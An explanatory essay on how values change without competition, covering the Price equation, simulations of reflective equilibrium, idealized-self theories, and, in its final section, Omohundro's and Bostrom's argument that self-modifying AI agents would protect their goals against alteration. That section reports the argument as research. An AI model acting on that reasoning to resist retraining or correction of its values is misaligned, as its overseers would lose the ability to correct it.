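# How Values Change Without Competition: Reflection, Self-Modification and Cultural Drift

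## What is value drift, and what remains when competition is set aside?

Value drift is a lasting change in what a person, an institution or a society ultimately aims at or considers good. American opinion on same-sex marriage is a recent example. It became more liberal between 2004 and 2018, although differences in family size favoured the opposing view. Vogl and Freese (2020), in *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, found that Americans with traditional views of the family have more children and more siblings than other Americans. They estimate that by 2018 differences in fertility had raised the number of adult opponents of same-sex marriage by 17 per cent. Neither conquest nor family size, then, explains the shift towards the liberal view.

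Values often spread through competition between carriers, in which the people or groups that hold a value survive, multiply or conquer more than others do. For example, settlers displace the people who lived on the land before them, or a sect with eight children per household outgrows one with two. Values also change a good deal without this competition. People reconsider their values and copy one another badly or selectively, and when they die, others who grew up differently replace them.

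### Which changes count

People use the term "value drift" in different ways. The EA Forum's *Value drift*, a reference entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), uses it for any change in the values of an individual or a community, welcome or unwelcome. A student who asked the same forum *Is value drift net positive net negative or neither* had also seen the term used much more narrowly, to mean losing the motivation to do altruistic things. LessWrong's *Value drift*, an entry on a related site, extends the term to AI systems and adds that the change is often unintended. The broad, neutral sense is more useful because it lets us say that values have changed without first deciding whether the change is an improvement. In this sense, a society has drifted whether it comes to abhor torture or to enjoy it.

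The definition turns on terminal values, the things people value for their own sake. Several other changes look much the same from outside:

- A change of factual belief. A doctor who stops bleeding her patients, having learned that it weakens them, wants what she wanted before, which is that they get well.
- A change of circumstances. A man who loses his job and stops giving to charity may care about the poor as much as ever.
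- A change in instrumental values, the things people value as a means to something else. Rulers who prized large families because they needed soldiers may lose interest in them once they fight with machines. What they wanted throughout was security.

A person's values have drifted in the strict sense if they would now choose differently even with the facts and their circumstances held fixed. For example, a woman who grew up believing that family honour was worth dying for may now see no worth in it, though she has learned no new fact about honour and her situation is the same.

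The test is hard to apply to real data. An American who dropped her opposition to same-sex marriage may have stopped valuing the traditional family for its own sake, or she may only have come to believe that such marriages do no harm. A poll that asks only whether she is for or against same-sex marriage records the same answer in both cases. The opening example is therefore firm evidence that moral opinion changed without help from fertility, but weaker evidence that ultimate values changed.

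People can also keep a word and change what they mean by it. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, remarks that the early Christians would probably consider many liberal forms of present-day Christianity heretical. Danaher, in *Axiological Futurism*, observes that people can stay committed to abstract values such as justice and friendship while their concrete ideas of them change. Justice, for instance, may come to include progressive taxation. He adds that this holds even if there are timeless moral truths, since people's awareness of those truths and attitudes to them would still vary. Value drift concerns the values people hold, so describing it doesn't require deciding whether any values are objectively correct.

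### The Price equation

A piece of bookkeeping from evolutionary biology makes the boundary with competition exact. George Price (1922–1975), a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a way to split any change in a population's average into two parts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in a form equivalent to this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

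Let z be how strongly a person holds some value, and z̄ the population average of z. Each person has successors in the next generation, whom we assume for now to be their children. A person's relative success, w, is the share of the next generation descended from them divided by their own share of the present generation. It averages exactly 1. Δz is the average z of a person's successors minus that person's own z. E is an average over the present generation, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

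The change in the average strength of a value equals a covariance term plus a transmission term. The covariance term is positive when people who hold the value strongly leave more successors than people who hold it weakly. The transmission term is the average difference in the value's strength between successors and the people they follow, with each person followed weighted by their number of successors.

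To derive this, let q be a person's share of the present population. The next generation's average is the sum of q·w·(z + Δz) over everybody, and the present average is the sum of q·z. The change in the average is therefore E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Because w averages 1, E(z) equals E(w)·E(z), so the first two terms are E(wz) − E(w)·E(z), which is the covariance of w and z.

Suppose that half of a population holds value A and the other half holds value B. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the average score is A's share of the population. (*Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* likewise treats the share of a type as a special case of the average.) Everyone has the same number of children, but 10 per cent of the A-holders' children switch to B and 4 per cent of the B-holders' children switch to A.

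- Success is 1 for everybody, so the covariance term is 0.
- The transmission term is ½ × (−0.10) + ½ × (+0.04) = −0.03.
- A falls from 50 to 47 per cent.

No one died early or remained childless because they held A. If the same switching rates continued, A's share of the population would keep falling until losses balanced gains, at two sevenths, or about 29 per cent.

A small change to the numbers reproduces the American pattern. If A-holders average 2.1 children and B-holders 1.9, with the same switching rates, the covariance term is +0.025, which favours A, and the transmission term is −0.0335. A's share still falls from 50 to 49.15 per cent, although its holders have more children.

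"Without selection" can now be defined precisely. It means that the covariance term is zero when success is measured by the survival and reproduction of carriers. People can have different numbers of children, as long as those numbers are uncorrelated with the value. Luck can also change a value's share. If a fever happens to kill a village of A-holders, A's share falls even though A hasn't lost any competition. Gardner handles this by defining w as expected success, averaged over possible outcomes, so that accidents cancel out. Carriers can also be whole societies, in which case the covariance term includes the effects of conquest.

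Real populations seldom meet the condition. In *Demography leads to more conservative European societies*, Fieder and Huber used two large surveys, one of 66,188 people in 15 countries and one of 121,248 in 12, to test whether political and family attitudes are related to number of children, and concluded that demography makes European societies more conservative. *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism* reports that people with egalitarian views of gender roles tend to have, or plan to have, fewer children. It adds that timing may also matter, since the children of young mothers reach adulthood sooner. Setting competition aside therefore means subtracting the effect of these differences in fertility from the values we observe. Vogl and Freese estimate that in the United States this effect adds 3 to 4 percentage points to opposition to same-sex marriage and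 abortion. They could not settle what causes the link between family size and conservatism, though religiosity and schooling account for much of it.

Critics have long complained that the equation is empty. Van Veelen and colleagues, whom Gardner cites, compared it to a footballer's joke that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. They are right that it predicts nothing, because it is an identity that holds for any two populations, and it does not supply the 10 and 4 per cent in the example. Gardner replies that a child learning football does need to be told what counts as winning. The equation gives a general definition of selection, which is all we need here.

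### Two meanings of "selection"

The definition depends on what counts as success, which writers on culture often measure by something other than number of children. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) measures a singer's success by the number of people who learn songs from him. By that measure, selection favors a style that attracts more learners, even if none of its singers has children.

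We can redo the worked example, with its 100 adults and 100 children, by supposing that each child who switched faithfully copied an adult from the other camp. The 50 A-holders then have 47 learners between them and the 50 B-holders have 53. Success is 0.94 for an A-holder and 1.06 for a B-holder, so the covariance term is −0.03. The transmission term is zero because every learner matches the adult they copied. A still falls by three points, but the whole fall has moved from the transmission term to the covariance term, even though nothing in the world has changed.

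This matters most for biased copying, where learners prefer one variant to another because of its content, its popularity or the standing of the people who hold it. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, calls this cultural selection, but notes that some of the modellers he draws on avoid the word "selection" and prefer "transmission bias". When success means survival and reproduction, biased copying falls in the transmission term and so belongs to the study of change without competition. For example, when a young man takes up his admired teacher's contempt for money, the value spreads without any difference in survival or reproduction.

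El Mouden, André and colleagues observed in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* that researchers had no generally agreed framework for defining selection or fitness in culture, and used Price's equation to propose one. Counting births also has a practical advantage, because a demographer can measure a covariance term based on births. Nettle concedes that it is far harder to trace who influenced whom than to count offspring.

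Different causes can produce almost the same trend. Nettle simulated three populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each newcomer learning from five predecessors. In the first, simple songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose singers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, learners preferred singers with complicated songs but simplified what they heard by more than enough to cancel that preference. Average complexity fell in all three populations, and the graphs look almost identical. A historian who sees a value spread over a century therefore cannot conclude from the trend alone that people preferred it.

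### Where the remaining change comes from

The transmission term contains everything that the covariance term leaves out. Mesoudi warns against reading it as a pure measure of how people transform what they learn, because it also includes changes in the environment and, when selection is strong, some of the effect of selection. In the example with unequal families, it was −0.0335 instead of −0.03 only because the A-holders had more children who could switch. For values, the term's contents fall roughly into the following groups.

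- Reflection. Someone notices that two of her convictions conflict, and gives one of them up.
- Deliberate editing. A person or an institution sets out to alter its own values, or to protect them from alteration. Tomasik expects this to matter more for computer minds, whose goals would be much easier to rewrite than a brain's.
- Chance, in the luck of who copies whom. Biased copying works through the same contacts between people, with a direction added. (The economist Robin Hanson uses "cultural drift" more widely, for something he considers a severe threat to whole cultures, as a reader complains under *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*.)
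- Changed concepts. A man who lived for the salvation of his soul stops believing in souls. His old aim now refers to nothing, and he has to restate it in other terms or drop it.
- Turnover of people. The old die, and the young who take their places learned different things. In the worked example this accounts for the entire change, since no adult in it ever changes his mind.

These processes overlap. One person can change their values through reflection, and others can then copy them. Generational turnover changes a population's average values only if something else has already made the young different from the old. The same accounting applies to a single long life if we treat a person each year as the successor to who they were the year before.

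Nettle has a more basic objection to accounts of this kind. They need one-way links from predecessors to successors, but much influence runs in both directions. When two people argue repeatedly and each shifts a little every time, neither one's final view is simply descended from the other's. He names moral judgement and political preference among the things that people reshape this way throughout their lives. The objection seriously weakens any attempt to measure a value's cultural success. It is less of a problem for the division used here, because births can still be counted however much people influence each other. But it means that the five sources are headings for separate inquiry, and nobody should expect to measure each one's share and add them up.

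### Danaher's proposal

Danaher, who works at NUI Galway, wants such inquiry to become its own field. He calls it axiological futurism (an axiology is a theory of what is good and bad) and defines it as systematic and explicit inquiry into the value systems open to future civilizations and how those civilizations might move between them. He complains that people who study the future tend to imagine great changes in technology but hardly any in values, and then judge the future by present standards.

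In Danaher's account, a value system specifies what is good or bad, whose good counts, how these rank against one another, and what attitude to take to them, such as maximizing a good or protecting it. It can change in three ways. People can add or remove goods, widen or narrow the circle of beings that matter, or rank things differently. He divides the causes into intellectual ones, such as argument and example, and material ones, such as new machines. He thinks it is probably no accident that slavery was legally abolished after industrialization had begun, when mechanization had reduced the need for slave labour. That example is a borderline case between drift and a mere change of circumstances. Danaher does not try to separate the two, because he expects ideas and material conditions to influence each other.

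Danaher is not much troubled by the objection that forecasts of this kind will be wrong, because the aim is to lay out scenarios and plan for them. He answers the worry that people cannot think outside their own moral outlook by saying that historians and anthropologists describe alien outlooks all the time without sharing them. Both replies are reasonable, but describing possible value systems does not show which changes are likely. For that, he turns to the historical record, comparisons between cultures and small experiments, since nobody can rerun a civilization's history.

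## Does careful reflection lead different people to the same values?

People tend to trust reflection more than any other source of value change. Someone who gives up a conviction after thinking hard about it seems to have learned something, while someone who picks up their neighbours' opinions may only have fitted in. If reflection also led people with different values to the same conclusions, a society's values would converge without conquest or differences in birth rates, but reflection might instead lead people who once agreed to disagree.

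The best-known account of careful reflection in ethics is reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's general principles and particular judgements fit together after she has adjusted each to the other. Nelson Goodman described the idea in 1955, and John Rawls later named it and used it in his theory of justice. Freivogel (2023) points out in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* that Rawls asked whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium but refused to speculate. Critics have complained since the 1970s that not everyone would.

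The answer depends partly on whether convergence means that people end up with the same values or only that they end up closer together than they began.

### How reflective equilibrium works

Suppose a man believes that lying is always wrong, but also judges that a family hiding refugees was right to lie to the soldiers at the door. He can give up the judgement or weaken the principle to permit lies that protect the innocent. The weaker principle also applies to other cases, such as perjury on behalf of an innocent friend, and he may dislike what it implies there and revise it again. He keeps adjusting his principles and judgements until they no longer conflict. In a "wide" version of this method, they must also fit his background theories, for instance about psychology or economics.

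This description leaves out how he should decide what to give up. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, filled the gap with a model that a computer can run. It starts from a fixed list of sentences on some topic and the arguments that connect them. A person accepts some of the sentences as her judgements, and chooses some as principles. Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, grade the combination:

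- Account (A) is high when her principles imply her judgements and little else. It equals 1 − (D/N)², where N is the number of questions on the list (a sentence and its denial make one question). D counts 1 for each judgement that the principles contradict or fail to imply, and 0.3 for each thing they imply on which she has no view.
- Systematicity (S) is high when a few principles imply a lot. It equals 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
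- Faithfulness (F) is high when she has kept the judgements she started with. It equals 1 − (d/N)², where d is the number she has dropped or reversed. She can add new judgements without penalty.

The overall score is a weighted average:

Z = a·A + s·S + f·F

The weights a, s and f add up to 1 and express how much she cares about each measure. She first holds her judgements fixed and picks the principles that give the highest Z. Then she holds those principles fixed and picks the judgements that give the highest Z. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that Z never falls and that the process always stops. They call a combination of principles and judgements a full equilibrium if no other combination would score higher and the principles imply all of the judgements and nothing more.

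### The trolley example

Freivogel illustrates the model with four sentences from a long-running debate about killing one person to save several:

1. A judge must not have an innocent woman executed on a false charge to save five hostages from rioters.
2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander on a bridge must not push a fat man into the trolley's path to save the five.
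4. A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Sentence 4 is a general ban on killing to save others. It implies sentences 1 and 3 and contradicts sentence 2. Our reasoner initially accepts the first three sentences and has no view on the ban. She gives account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10.

She looks for principles first. The ban contradicts one of her judgements and adds a claim she hasn't considered, so D is 1.3 and account is 1 − (1.3/4)², or 0.894. Systematicity is 1, because the ban is her only principle. Her score is 0.942. If she instead treated her three judgements as three principles, account would rise to 0.994 but systematicity would fall to 0.75, for a score of 0.909. She therefore adopts the ban.

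Next she reconsiders her judgements. If she accepts the ban but still thinks that the bystander may divert the trolley, she scores 0.966. If she reverses that judgement, she loses a little faithfulness but gains full account, and her score rises to 0.994. No further change raises it, so she stops, now sure that the bystander may not divert the trolley, though she was sure at the start that he may.

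The result depends on her weights. In a check on his findings, Freivogel also ran the model with weights of 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, which describe someone much more attached to her first convictions. Putting those weights into the same formulas reverses the outcome:

| Where she ends up | A | S | F | Z at 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Z at 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the ban, reverses her view of the switch | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.994 | 0.9725 |
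| Keeps all three judgements as principles, rejects the ban | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9125 | 0.975 |

Two people could therefore agree on every case, accept every argument and reason without error, yet still disagree about the switch, only because they give different weight to simple principles and to keeping their initial judgments. Facts about trolleys cannot settle that difference. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method should fix these weights, whether they should vary with the topic, or whether each person may choose her own.

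Even a single person with fixed weights may reach more than one equilibrium. In another example from Beisbart and colleagues, a person starts with five judgements and has two rival principles available. Each principle implies three of the judgements and contradicts one. The two principles lead to different equilibria with the same score, and the model picks one at random. This is a small case of path dependence, where the end point depends on the order of events or on small early choices.

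### What simulated reasoners do

To see how often such differences matter, Freivogel generated 13,000 random argument structures, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments. For each structure he drew two random sets of starting judgements, representing two people who consider the same topic with different convictions. All 26,000 resulting set-ups used the weights 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. When the model's options tied, he followed every branch.

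About half of the set-ups, 13,621, led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77 per cent led to exactly one. In the rest, a person could reach different end points from the same start. Freivogel then looked at the 2,444 pairs in which both people had a single end point. The two people reached the same one in only 648 pairs, or 27 per cent.

He found more agreement when he used a looser standard, under which two people's views are compatible if someone could hold all of them at once without contradiction. By that standard, 7 per cent of the pairs were compatible before reflection and 31 per cent were afterwards. The average sentence-by-sentence similarity of their views also rose, from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, 17 per cent of the pairs that started out compatible ended up incompatible.

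These figures somewhat overstate how much reflection brings people's values together. They leave out the people who never reached a full equilibrium. Many pairs were also incompatible at the start only because one of the two held contradictory views, so some of the new compatibility comes from people making their own views consistent without moving closer to each other.

In a second test, Freivogel took 30 argument structures and tried all 2,186 possible starting positions for each. In a typical structure, 870 starting positions led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria. Reflection in this model therefore narrows the options a great deal, but it doesn't rule out particular conclusions. In all 30 structures, every sentence belonged to some equilibrium, and so did its denial.

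*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) is much less encouraging. It simulates communities of ten people who think about cases one at a time. A case is a string of yes-or-no answers about its features, such as YYYN. A principle consists of a typical case and a tolerance, which is how far other cases may differ from the typical one and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition to accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with a person's principle, she can change the typical case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. Once she has judged a case, she never reopens it. The rules guarantee that each person reaches her own equilibrium.

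When the ten people began with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria. Starting with the same principle helped them converge, but they still drifted apart, and they drifted further when they had more intuitions. They reliably reached few equilibria only when they also shared the same habits for resolving conflicts, ranking of which features matter, number of intuitions and order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to ever meet all these conditions.

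One of their examples shows how a single choice can leave people with different principles. Two women start with the same principle: accept the typical case, YYYN, and any case that differs from it in at most one feature. They then meet NYYY, which both feel they should accept, but which their principle excludes because it differs in two features. One woman changes her typical case to NYYN, and the other changes hers to YYYY. Both new principles include NYYY and still include YYYN, but the women now disagree about six of the 16 possible cases. They will therefore be revising different principles when they meet the next awkward case.

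Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tested whether shared intuitions could keep people in agreement. They gave everyone intuitions that clustered around one key feature, so that a case could seem acceptable only if it had that feature. This helped when intuitions were rare, but it made no visible difference once people had intuitions about more than about a tenth of the cases.

### Why the two studies differ

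The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's ten-person study counted only identical end points as agreement, and Freivogel's pairs usually did not reach identical end points either. His more hopeful results concern views that become compatible or more alike, which the ten-person study did not measure.

The two studies also had different starting points. Freivogel's pairs began with randomly chosen judgements that mostly clashed, so their views could move much closer. In the most favourable runs of the other study, everyone began with the same principle, so they could only keep agreeing or diverge.

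The models also describe different kinds of thinker. Freivogel's reasoner surveys the whole topic at once and can revise anything, so the order in which she meets cases makes no difference. In the other model, a person learns about cases gradually and is bound by her earlier verdicts, as a judge is bound by precedent, so small early choices limit her later ones. Most human reflection is probably closer to this second model, although people do reopen old questions.

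Finally, Freivogel's reasoners all prefer simple principles with wide implications, and only a few such principles exist for any topic, so reasoners who start from different views tend to reach the same ones. He thinks this preference explains most of the agreement and that critics of reflective equilibrium often overlook it. His own checks only partly support him. With faithfulness held at 0.10, raising the weight on systematicity, which represents this preference, from 0.20 to 0.35 left final compatibility at 31 per cent, and it rose to 57 per cent only when the weight reached 0.55. The weight on account changed at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of systematicity. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) later tested four variants of the model across a broad range of settings in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. The results depended so heavily on the weights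 and the number of sentences that they declined to draw a general conclusion about how well the variants perform.

In both studies, the simulated reasoners never talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities agree mainly because their members do. For example, courts follow earlier rulings, and philosophy teachers tell their classes which answer to a puzzle most people accept. If that suspicion is right, much of what looks like agreement through reflection is biased copying, but the simulations can't measure how much. The simulated reasoners also never get bored, forget earlier decisions or defend a conclusion because a friend holds it.

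### The values of an idealized self

Some philosophers give reflection a larger role. For them it does more than change a person's values, because its ideal outcome determines what her true values are. Such views often go by the name of ideal-advisor theories, since they treat an improved version of a person as the authority on what she should want. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing is valuable independently of what anyone cares about.
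2. People can still be wrong about what is valuable for them. They act on false beliefs, hold convictions that conflict and have desires they wish they didn't have.
3. These are the mistakes that a person would correct if she knew more and thought better.
4. So a thing is truly valuable for her if, and because, she would value it after making those corrections.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, extended the idea from one person to humanity. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an advanced AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished they were. The proposal therefore depends on those improved people largely agreeing.

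The argument depends most on its third premise, which is most plausible for errors of fact. A man who gives money to a fraudulent charity wants to help the poor, and once he learns the truth he will give elsewhere. But the information only helps him get what he already wanted. A woman may know every relevant fact and still be torn between loyalty to her family and an equal concern for everyone. An improved version of her would have to settle that conflict, so the theory needs an account of how she would do it.

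One objection is that the idealized self is indeterminate. A person might reach different values depending on which books she read first, or on how she weighed simple principles against strong intuitions. In the trolley table, for example, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 lead to one "true" value, while 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44 lead to its opposite. Defenders can reply that a vague standard still settles clear cases, just as some men are plainly bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs make a man bald. If nearly all the improved versions of a person would reject some project, she has good reason to drop it, even if they disagree about much else. Freivogel's simulations give this reply some support, because a single starting point led to equilibria that between them contained every sentence and its denial in only 8 of 30,879 runs. A single person's possible selves may therefore agree on many questions,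 even where the possible selves of a whole population do not.

The theory may also be circular, because someone has to choose the method of improvement. If a person chooses it using her present preferences, those preferences are not scrutinized as all her others are, and they may be foolish. A zealot, for example, might choose a method that never exposes him to a contrary argument. If she has to use her improved preferences, we need to know how to improve them first. Requiring the improved self to endorse the method that produced it doesn't help, since a convert to a cult usually endorses the process that converted him. The choice might not matter if most reasonable methods led to much the same values, but that would again require convergence, this time among methods, and the simulations give no assurance of it.

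Another objection is that the theory makes people passive. Under the theory, a person should find out what her improved self would choose, but that self also has to choose and has nobody better to consult. If the improved self asks what she should do, the answer is "whatever you would do with full knowledge", but she already has full knowledge, so at some point somebody must decide without this guidance. Defenders can avoid the loop by appealing to desires, which arise without a decision, instead of judgements about what is good. They can also accept the objection and treat the improved self as an adviser whom the person may overrule, but they then give up the theory's boldest claim, that the improved self settles what a person's true values are.

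### More time and better advice

People might still disagree about values only because they have little time to think and reason poorly. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) examines whether people would agree about what makes the future good if they had help from superintelligent AI.

There are serious reasons to expect agreement. Much moral disagreement rests on disagreement about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disputes come from reasoning errors that both sides would recognize if someone pointed them out. AI advisers could correct many of these factual and reasoning errors and find arguments that no human has thought of. They could also simulate a person's reflection billions of times, from different starting points and by different methods. The essay accepts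 all of this and adds that people would be more likely to agree in their moral beliefs if there were moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. It still concludes that people are unlikely to reach broad agreement on the right values and act on them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think present agreement is a poor guide to whether people would agree after reflection, because it mostly concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful to almost anyone. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter can both support hospitals. With enough technology, the first might want to fill the world with undifferentiated bliss, which would leave hardly any desires to satisfy. They also compare reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot and go ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very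 far apart.

The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same places. In Freivogel's model, positions did converge, with hundreds of starting positions leading to about 22 equilibria. But Freivogel fixed the sentences and arguments in advance. Better advisers would keep supplying new ones, as in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, where each new case gave people another chance to diverge.

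Forethought's essay makes a stronger argument about what it calls free parameters, the many details that a moral view has to fill in. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain most of it and what kinds of brain or computer produce those experiences most efficiently. If no moral truth exists independently of people's attitudes, it is hard to see why people reflecting separately should reach the same answers. The method of reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give intuition against simplicity. In the trolley example, changing those weights was enough to reverse a conclusion.

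How much this matters depends on how much agreement one needs. The essay requires very close agreement because it holds that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value possible, so even small remaining disagreements could lose much of that value. For people who only need to live together, values that are closer together, or merely compatible, may be enough. Freivogel's results make that kind of convergence more plausible than complete agreement.

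Reflection also changes people's values only if they are willing to accept its conclusions. Forethought suspects that most people would consider their idealized selves undesirably alien, or would ask their advisers only how to pursue the values they already have, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. In the essay's example, someone buying her partner a birthday present may strongly suspect that after ages of reflection she would find no good reason to put her partner's interests above a stranger's, but she may well buy the present anyway.

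## Would a mind that could edit its own values keep them?

Someone who fears that long reflection would weaken her loyalty to her partner can avoid reflecting, but she cannot directly secure that loyalty or delete it. A mind with full control over its own workings could do either. Several writers on AI have argued that such a mind would guard its values more closely than people guard theirs, though its control might seem to make its values likely to change faster than anyone's.

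### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes as better or worse. In his example, which Tomasik quotes, an arsonist alters a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. Its later self would destroy the collection that its present self wants to preserve, so the agent has every reason to stop him. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency goal-content integrity. The reasoning runs as follows:

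1. An agent judges the possible results of its actions by the values it has now.
2. If its terminal values changed, its later actions would serve the new values, and would serve its present values worse.
3. The agent can foresee this.
4. It can prevent the change.
5. So its present values give it a reason to prevent the change.

The conclusion doesn't apply to instrumental values, which an agent will revise when it finds a better means to its ends. It also doesn't require the agent to be emotionally attached to its values. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have good reason to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it. He thinks that preserving its goals might matter even more to a software agent than surviving. A program with many copies loses little when one disappears, provided the others still pursue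 the same goals.

### Three ways of valuing the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts the argument in mathematical form. At each step in its model, an agent acts in the world and chooses the utility function or the policy (its rule for choosing actions) that it will have at the next step. The utility function, u, scores each step from 0 to 1. Later scores count for less because a score k steps away is multiplied by γ to the power k, where γ is the discount factor. A future that scores 1 at every step is therefore worth 1/(1 − γ).

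The agent can calculate the value of an action, Q, in three ways. E is the average over what it expects to happen, and V is the value of everything that follows:

- Hedonistic: Q = E[next u + γ·V(present policy)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[present u + γ·V(present policy)]
- Realistic: Q = E[present u + γ·V(next policy)]

A hedonistic agent evaluates the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but doesn't account for how an edit will change its actions. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes that effect into account.

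Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum score to every outcome. To put numbers on their example, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a perfect future is worth 10. The agent expects to score 0.6 per step while it cares about chess and 0.1 per step after it stops.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the edit | What it does |
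|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Edits itself |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Is indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps its goal |

The realistic agent calculates a value of 1.5 because its present move still earns 0.6 and its later moves, at 0.1 each, are together worth 0.9 after discounting. Only the hedonistic agent has a reason to edit its goal, but the ignorant agent might still harm itself by doing so because it expects no loss.

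Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only switch to policies that do equally well by its original utility function, though it may still rewrite itself to run faster. They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology, because such agents are defined as judging outcomes by their present values and foreseeing the effects of their choices. But the proof makes the assumptions of the informal argument explicit. A man offered a drug that would make him content with a dull job might ask how satisfied he would feel afterwards, which is the hedonistic calculation. He might instead ask whether he would still write the novel he cares about now. Only the second question gives him a reason to keep his values, and he could be intelligent without asking it.

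### When giving up a value serves it

The proof also assumes that an edit doesn't affect what the agent observes afterwards, and that no utility function rewards or penalizes the edit itself. In effect, nobody else reacts to the agent's values, and the agent has no preferences about which values it holds. Without these assumptions, the agent may serve its present values better by changing them.

Other people can make it worthwhile for a mind to change its values. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. A book-loving machine that expects its captors to destroy it if it refuses to change may save hundreds of books, rather than none, by agreeing to care about their cattle as well. Bostrom adds that if an agent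 is missing good deals because partners don't trust it, it could make keeping its word a terminal value and let others inspect its code to confirm the change. He also says an agent may delete a detailed preference to save storage space if it will almost never meet a situation in which the preference matters.

In all of these cases the agent still judges by its present values, which is consistent with the argument. The cases refute only the claim that it will always resist change. But a change in values made as part of a bargain can outlast the bargain, since the machine that now cares about cattle has no reason to stop when its captors leave.

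Some agents have values about their values. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "second-order desire" for a desire to have, or not to have, another desire. An addict who wants to be free of his craving has such a desire, and would gladly edit the craving away. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose terminal goal is to become an agent motivated by compassion. If it isn't yet compassionate, changing itself would serve its present values. Whether an agent with conflicting desires preserves its values depends on which desire it acts on when it edits them.

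An agent can also be unsure what its values should be. *Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, describes a design Dewey published in 2011, in which an agent spreads its confidence over several utility functions and updates it with experience. The post's example is a delivery drone that gives equal weight to delivering to a customer's home and to his workplace, and can find out where he is for a small penalty. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.1. Under Dewey's rule, the drone scores each future with the values it would hold after learning, so finding out is worth 0.9 and guessing only 0.5. If it used its present half-and-half values throughout, either address would score 0.5 whatever it learned, so it would guess rather than take the penalty.

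Similarly, Bostrom suspects that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. The argument for goal preservation still partly applies to an open-minded agent of this kind. The agent would welcome changes that its own learning rule produces, but it would have reason to resist anyone who tampered with that rule.

### Murder-Gandhi

An agent may also accept a series of small changes that together give it values it would never have agreed to adopt all at once. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die. The same person then offers him a million dollars for a pill that removes only 1 per cent of his original reluctance to kill. Gandhi accepts, because he would still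 be very unlikely to hurt anyone and the money could save lives. The person then repeats the offer.

Suppose that each version of Gandhi will accept becoming up to five points less reluctant than he is now, but no more.

| Pills taken | Money received | Reluctance of the man deciding | Lowest level he would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 100 | 95 |
| 5 | $5 million | 95 | 90 |
| 50 | $50 million | 50 | 45 |
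| 95 | $95 million | 5 | 0 |
| 100 | $100 million | 0 | No limit left |

The original Gandhi plans to stop at 95. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95, and he is willing to go down to 90. His limit falls by one point with every pill, so no single pill crosses it. After 100 pills he has $100 million and no objection to murder. If each pill instead removed 1 per cent of his remaining reluctance, he would lose it more slowly, with 37 per cent left after 100 pills and 5 per cent after about 300.

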